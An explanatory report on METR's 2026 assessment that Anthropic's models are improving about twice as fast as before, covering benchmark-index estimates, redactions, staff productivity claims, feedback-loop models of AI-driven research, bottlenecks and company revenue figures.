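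METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. The effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal test scores, training records, headcounts and spending on AI agents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

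### How fast Anthropic's index is rising

The AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, combines the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the AECI before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In April 2026 Anthropic estimated its earlier rate at about 15.5 AECI points a year. If Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling also holds for the AECI, a rate 1.9 times as high would cut the doubling time of the 80% time horizon from about four months to about two.

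The confidence interval accounts only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied that distribution, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the best models already pass most of Anthropic's tests, so how much better the newest model seems depends on how hard the analyst assumes the few remaining tasks are.

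| Estimate | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The range in the last row is a judgment, not a statistical interval. METR says a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised it. The judgment draws on interviews and internal data as well as the index, and some members of the team disagreed with it.

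METR had not expected this result. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's text, its staff thought a large acceleration would be surprising because research tends to yield less as a field advances and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evaluators changed their minds despite their expectations, so it is less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

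### What the unreleased models add

METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so released and unreleased models are dated the same way. Using release dates for some models and earlier internal dates for others would make the recent part of the curve look too steep.

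The extra models help to distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace. Suppose Anthropic's index had been rising by 15 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview might have brought a single jump of 6 points in April 2026, after which the old pace resumed, or the pace might have doubled in October 2025. In April 2026, the best model would be 6 points above the old trend in the first case and 7.5 points above it in the second, a difference too small to detect. By October 2026, it would still be 6 points above the old trend in the first case but 15 points above it in the second.

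Anthropic's calculations in April varied so much with the assumed date of the change of pace that little could be concluded at that stage. Growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the change came with the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 4.28 times as fast if it came with Opus 4.6 in February. The second figure covered only about two months, so it depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 followed soon afterwards and scored only about one point above the old trend. That seemed to support a one-off jump, but Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score was little guide to Anthropic's best work.

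Models 2, 3 and 4 extend the record by about half a year, and METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump once they were included.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd listed several reasons it might be ahead of the trend even if AI had not sped up research. The result could be chance, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might also have increased training compute, the computing power used to train a model, by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. A company can bring future progress forward this way, but it cannot keep increasing its spending at such a rate.

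Chance is now a weaker explanation for the acceleration, because several later models support the faster trend. Training compute may still matter, but METR is confident that its growth did not speed up in a way that could account for the faster rise in scores.

Catching up with rivals is harder to dismiss as an explanation for a company's faster progress. Suppose a company has been gaining 15 points a year, the same rate as the industry's record, but is 5 points behind its best rival. If it catches up within a year, it gains 20 points. Its progress has sped up by a third, even though the industry's record is rising no faster than before.

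METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record to catching up. But a company can catch up only until it reaches the front, and Fable 5.2 now leads Epoch's index.

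The 1.4 figure is probably more useful for judging whether AI as a whole has reached a bend. It is also close to the public data, in which Epoch's record score has risen about 1.3 times as fast since GPT-5 as it did in the year before. Anthropic's higher figure matters more if its recent gains come from a way of working that other companies can copy.

The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which METR counts among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace was a fifth higher than the measured one, the main estimate would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, because it saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' practical usefulness.

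#### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The simplest reading is that 80% of the additional speed comes from AI and 20% from everything else. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, then without AI it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies its speed by about 1.7. This is the AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the faster pace that AI causes by doing research. If Anthropic were progressing at three times its old pace, AI would multiply its speed by about 2.1.

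This figure is much less certain than the rise in scores. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI contributed more later. A single growth rate fitted to the whole period since October 2025 cannot separate the two stages. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share due to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed.

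Staff told METR that the estimated speedup comes mainly from AI assisting people, rather than running the research itself. The models cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. Whether faster research will keep speeding up further research is a separate question, studied with growth models.

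### What Anthropic disclosed and what it removed

According to Naam, Anthropic says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. Brinsa recounts that in its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a doubling. Anthropic was less definite in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below a factor of two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

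According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the new assessment and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

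The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. But an outsider who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" will think the company is some way below the threshold. Anthropic would have informed readers more accurately by publishing the estimate with its range.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where it relied on this evidence but could not show it, and it acknowledges that readers must depend on its judgment more than they ideally should.

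Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that other companies could use them to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. In his statement, carried by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

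The assessment had other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and fast progress attracts investors. But its public estimate was lower than METR's, so there is no sign that it exaggerated the acceleration in August.

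### Why faster staff do not mean equally fast progress

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than the index shows. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them. Even an accurate answer would describe only labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI help than without it.

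A simple calculation shows how a large labour uplift can go with a much smaller acceleration. Suppose a share f of the time needed to improve a model is work that AI makes 12 times as fast, while the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The total time then falls to

(1 − f) + f/12

of what it was. If f is about 0.55, the total time halves and the pace of progress doubles. Employees could be entirely right that they do this work 12 times as fast while the company improves its models only twice as fast. Making the same work infinitely fast would raise the overall pace to only about 2.2 times, unless AI also shortened the rest.

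Extra work may also be less valuable. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If they had been skipping the least promising ones, ten times as many experiments would lead to less than ten times as many discoveries.

Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with polls. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate labour uplift. Assuming that a line of new code is as useful and as concise as a line from before 2025, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output under every standard economic model he tried. That assumption is easy to doubt, because AI can easily produce long code. Kwa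 stresses that the estimate is his own view and that others at METR disagree with it.

#### What happened when METR timed developers

METR's best-known evidence against self-reports comes from a randomised trial with AI tools from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

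An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's 12-fold figure to about eight-fold, which would still be a large gain. More importantly, the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. There is no reason to think the error would be the same size with better tools, different work or a quick vote on Slack.

The 19% figure is also old, and METR describes it as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. By February 2026, METR had collected new data from developers that pointed towards a speedup. But trials like this become harder to run as AI tools improve. In the follow-up, some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. Leaving out those tasks would tend to make AI look less useful than it was.

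Surveys outside Anthropic give smaller numbers than its polls. In a survey of 349 technical workers, summarized in METR's *Featured Research*, the median self-reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt even that estimate. The survey covered AI from early 2026 and asked about value, which may rise less than speed if people spend some of the time they save on minor tasks.

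In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could affect the answers. Employees' impressions are therefore consistent with a doubling but add little to the case for it. Most of the evidence comes from the index and the redacted internal measures.

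### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges such work could affect the whole series.

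According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated the data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through the two published values, 1% in February and 26% in August, reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-curve through the same values reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. Neither curve accounts for whether the remaining work is harder to automate.

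Claude leading a quarter of the work also has a limited effect on the pace of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if the 26% is mostly tasks that rarely delayed anyone. A rapid rise in the index therefore need not produce an equally rapid rise in the AECI.

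### How often AI succeeds at the companies' own work

OpenAI and Google have published a more concrete measure, the share of tasks of a given length that AI completes successfully in their researchers' daily work. In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly figures for January to July, and in November it extended the series and revised its method. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

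Naam used these charts to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He compared the results with time horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch index, using the rule that the horizon doubles with every five points.

| Company | 80% task length in its own work | Extrapolated 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 |
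| OpenAI | About 16 minutes | About 9 hours | 33 |

The extrapolated horizons in the table follow from Naam's task lengths and ratios. His number for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the AI's tools. He reports that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by an even larger factor, more than 100.

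Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, not people who already know it. Naam cites an estimate that specialists may be up to ten times as fast, so a task that takes a specialist 16 minutes could take METR's testers 160. After a full tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would still be three to four times too long.

The extrapolation is also a likely source of error, because very few recent models have a measured horizon against which to test the rule of five points. Naam himself says that Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's chart, less than half the nine hours in his comparison for OpenAI. His figures are stronger evidence against converting index scores into hours of ordinary work than against METR's measurements.

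The required success rate makes a large difference here as well. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon in the company's own work was probably about two hours, compared with about a quarter of an hour at 80%. Even the two-hour figure is far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February, although OpenAI's October models were newer.

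#### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, the capabilities that matter for AI research will improve far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

Results for longer tasks make the slowdown less certain. On tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.85. Under METR's formula, with the slope METR found for Opus 4.5, this corresponds to task length doubling about two and a half times in seven months, or roughly once every three months. With a slope of 1, task length grows by the same factor as the odds, which is about one and a half doublings (log₂ 2.85), or one every 4.6 months. Both rates are faster than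 METR's long-run trend of one doubling about every seven months.

These calculations show that progress can look slow at one success rate and fast at another, even in the same company's data. They do not refute Naam, because much of the gain could have come before June. Progress at 80% success can also lag behind progress at 50% if models get better at difficult tasks but still make careless mistakes on short ones.

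Naam's results also don't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. His estimates mainly concern the length of task that AI can complete reliably at OpenAI and Google, whereas METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are gaining benchmark points. An assistant that reliably handles only 16-minute tasks can still speed up research a great deal if a researcher's day contains many of them and checking the results takes little time. METR's interviewees described this kind of help rather than AI that runs long projects alone. However, the 80% figures weigh against reading a doubled pace at Anthropic as a sign that AI can already replace its researchers.

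The success rate in daily use is also a flawed measure of progress because researchers choose which tasks to give the AI. As models improve, researchers may give them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as ability rises. Or they may learn which tasks suit the AI and stop giving it the others, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. To separate these effects from progress, a company would have to run each new model on the same set of real tasks.

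## Models of whether AI-driven research speeds itself up

The doubled pace at Anthropic is a one-time increase in the growth rate unless something keeps raising the rate. Forecasters have in mind recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that an explosion would have to follow. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow if each improvement made the next one harder to find, or if some other input ran short.

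### The feedback equation and its threshold

Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how economists apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

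growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (unrelated to the slope of METR's curves) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stayed the same, A would keep rising and its growth rate would keep falling.

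AI changes this because more efficient software lets a company run more AI workers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, L equals the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With C fixed, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

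Small differences between the exponents greatly change the growth path. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If λ exceeds β by 0.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic, reaching infinity in the model after about 60 months. If λ is 0.1 below β, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the tenth takes seven and a half months.

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth rates. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, meaning that reaching a given capability takes a third as much computing power as the year before. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers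 and the supply of chips have each grown about that fast. The ratio is then 1, which is exactly the threshold. But they also list an estimate of tenfold software progress a year, which would make the ratio 2.1.

The equation represents better AI as more workers who are all equally clever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests that this result may understate what could happen, since AI could also do research that makes AI more intelligent.

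### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra measures capability by "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms (Anthropic has called these gains "compute multipliers"). Growth rates add when quantities are multiplied, so if algorithmic gains grew at a rate s and training compute at a rate c, effective compute grew at s + c. To double that rate while c stays the same, algorithmic gains have to grow at 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times their old rate. Cotra puts this factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, which means training compute contributed between half as much growth as algorithms and the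 same amount. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

This step relies on METR's conclusion that growth in training compute did not speed up. If it did, software progress needed to speed up less. The factor also depends on the old growth rates. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Those rates would raise the factor to 3.3.

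Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important and that each can partly substitute for the other. She combines them in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour. Finding compute multipliers 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

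The square is only a convenient assumption. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the exponent on labour equals labour's share of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training AI models. An exponent of a third would replace the square with a cube.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Cotra's own: capabilities advance twice as fast, exponent of 1/2 | 4 to 9 |
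| Exponent of 1/3 | 8 to 27 |
| Exponent of 2/3 | 3 to 5 |
| Capabilities advance 1.4 times as fast | About 3 |
| Capabilities advance 3 times as fast | 16 to 25 |

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the starting figure. Both keep Cotra's exponent and her assumption about training compute, but one starts from METR's estimate for all developers and the other from the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

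Cotra's last adjustment is for diminishing returns. When software improves faster, researchers use up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months, though it could be substantially more or less.

The feedback equation allows a rough check of Cotra's tenfold figure. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year and λ and β both equal 1. After six months of software progress at twice the normal rate, software is 1.7 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and the labour uplift needed to sustain that rate has risen from 4 to 12. At three times the normal rate, the required uplift rises from 9 to 81 over the same period. The tenfold figure therefore fits the bottom of Cotra's range better than the top, unless the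 difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly than the calculation assumes.

Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's informal staff polls. But she means a demanding kind of uplift, which she compares to a "time warp bubble" where every researcher gets ten days for each day outside, so everything they do, including thinking and reading, is ten times faster. Someone answering a quick poll may have meant only that they finish their usual tasks much sooner.

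She then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A tenfold uplift today cannot establish that the acceleration will compound, because that happens only if better AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Her own adjustment for diminishing returns shows why a large uplift might only hold the pace steady.

### Estimates that the loop is still too weak

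Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly. They ask how much one more point on Epoch's index must raise research effort for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their test multiplies three numbers, and the result can be called the strength of the loop:

strength = return to research × effort gained per index point × index points gained from better software

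They set the return to research, λ/β, at 1. They set the last number at 6.5, because past models gained about 6.5 points whenever training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better software helps as much as more compute, so gaining one point requires about 15% more efficiency. If one point also adds 15% to research effort, that effort eventually produces 15% more efficiency and with it another point. The strength is then 1, and the loop just sustains itself. If a point adds less than 15% to research effort, each round brings a smaller gain than the one before.

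Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which gives a strength of about 0.56. The researchers consider even this too high, because staff probably overestimated their gains and labour is only one input to research. They add that the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate what the latest models contribute.

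A higher return to research could reverse their conclusion. If software improves tenfold a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. But a threefold yearly improvement fits the rest of the calculation better. If software efficiency triples and training compute quadruples every year, the index should gain about 16 points a year, close to what Epoch measured before the latest records. With tenfold software progress, it would gain 24 points a year. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would make the return smaller. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

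Naam (2026) is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate comes from his own model of the loop and the data available in September. A loop that weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on Cunningham's scale. Cunningham's formula gives 0.14 assuming that AI doubled researchers' labour over those 16 points, rather than quadrupling it, and that labour accounts for half of research effort. A doubling is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, so Naam's estimate doesn't require extreme assumptions.

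He supports it with evidence that AI can do little unaided. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. These figures are better evidence about full automation than about the loop, since supervised assistants also add research effort.

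By late November 2026, neither Naam nor Cunningham and colleagues appear to have revised their estimates in response to METR's report. In a July note on their paper published by METR (2026), Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Putting METR's numbers into the Cunningham formula barely changes the result. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic's index would have gained about 29 points in the year to October 2026. If the whole 12-fold productivity gain came in that year, productivity again rose by about 9% per index point. Staff reported a much larger gain than in April, but the models had also improved much more.

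### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If its strength is 0.5, every point gained from hiring or new chips leads to half a point more, which leads to another quarter, and so on, for a total of two points. In general, a loop of constant strength S eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − S).

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
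|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

A loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would therefore produce a lasting doubling of the pace. Such a doubling fits the Cunningham estimate well, so METR's finding does not by itself refute their view that the loop can't yet sustain itself. It fits Naam's estimate badly if AI caused most of the doubling, because a strength of 0.2 would raise the pace by only a quarter. His estimate looks more plausible if much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with rivals, as he argues. Even if AI caused all of the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers, the loop's strength would be about 0.3, and it would need to be about three and a half times stronger to sustain itself.

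Other readings are possible because the pace takes time to settle. A loop that strengthened only recently could still be speeding up toward a higher rate. A one-off jump in AI's usefulness could also double the pace for a while, until new ideas became harder to find and progress slowed again. The table also shows that approaching the threshold matters almost as much as crossing it. An increase in the loop's strength from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the pace again, which would look to outsiders very much like the start of an explosion.

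In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought who has worked on several of these models, thinks METR's report strengthens the case for an intelligence explosion, but writes that it "could still go either way". He breaks the feedback loop into stages. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour, and that research effort produces somewhat more progress, than he used to believe. He has changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour can make up for limited computing power. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

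### What could slow the loop

In the interviews reported in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers said the main limit on the speed of AI research is the time it takes to run experiments, which depends on computing power. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, so adding a huge number of automated researchers would not speed up progress enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models, with nearly all the rest spent on experiments.

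How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Under Cotra's Cobb-Douglas assumption, enough labour can speed research up by any amount. Suppose instead that research effort is 2/(1/L + 1/E), where L is labour, E is experimental compute and both start at 1. Unlimited labour alone would then only double research effort, and the 2.5- to 3-fold increase behind Cotra's calculation would be impossible. If AI did cause most of Anthropic's acceleration, limits this tight are unlikely. Davidson agrees that METR's finding counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, but points out that it doesn't test the milder view he considers more plausible, in which computing power caps progress at several times today's pace.

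Attempts to measure the limit from company data, including Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), have been inconclusive. That paper used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how easily AI companies replace one with the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

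A shortage of training compute could slow the loop even if experiments did not. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the initial training stage have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may help only in larger training runs, so AI researchers could discover them faster than their company could add the computing power needed to use them. But the same pattern could arise because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods suited to larger runs. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

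Companies can also overcome some of these limits by spending more. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, adding a second feedback loop to the one through research. This loop is slower because companies have to raise the money and build the data centres, and local opposition can get in the way. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

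The feedback equation already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find, but a single exponent may describe that effect badly. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research effort. Some improvements have a fixed ceiling. If the code that runs a model on its chips uses half of their capacity, better code can at most double the speed. AI may be especially good at this kind of work because a computer can check the result at once. It could therefore bring a burst of progress that ends when the easy gains are gone.

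Data could be another limit. Some researchers argue that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as removing bad text from the training material or buying better examples. Filtering out bad text probably helps only once, but AI might produce other kinds of data itself, including the practice tasks companies use for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study which found that most past improvements let models learn more from the same data. If so, data is less likely to run short.

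Each round of the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, even in theory, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took four months, a company could complete only three rounds a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, since each round might bring a larger gain than the last, but the curve would never become vertical. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect a similar outcome because growth of this kind in nature usually meets friction and bends into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to AI research.

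Tasks that AI cannot do become more important as it gets better at the rest. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Choosing which research to pursue may limit progress in this way, though AI is getting better at it. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

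Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, than in all abilities at once. Capability indices could then rise faster and faster while the value of AI to most businesses grew no faster than before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises a similar doubt about METR's finding, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

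## Revenue, adoption and productivity data

Many people look for the upturn in economic data instead of in test scores. If AI can do work that employers pay people to do, companies should buy it, reorganise around it and eventually produce more per hour worked. In 2026, some measures of these changes are rising very steeply and others are almost flat.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic published them itself, mostly in its IPO filing of 26 October 2026. The table combines yearly totals from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with quarterly ones from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) and from a Russian news article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

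| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Multiple of the previous year or quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 |

Between 2023 and 2025, revenue doubled about every three and a half months. The doubling time fell to 2.3 months in the second quarter of 2026 and rose to 5.4 months in the third. Revenue also grew by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second ($5.4 billion against $6.8 billion). A chart of revenue would have shown a sharp upward bend in July and slowing growth by November.

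OpenAI's figures come from press reports. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, relies on an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors. It reports that third-quarter revenue was almost 50% higher than in the second quarter and almost three times as high as a year earlier. OpenAI declined to comment.

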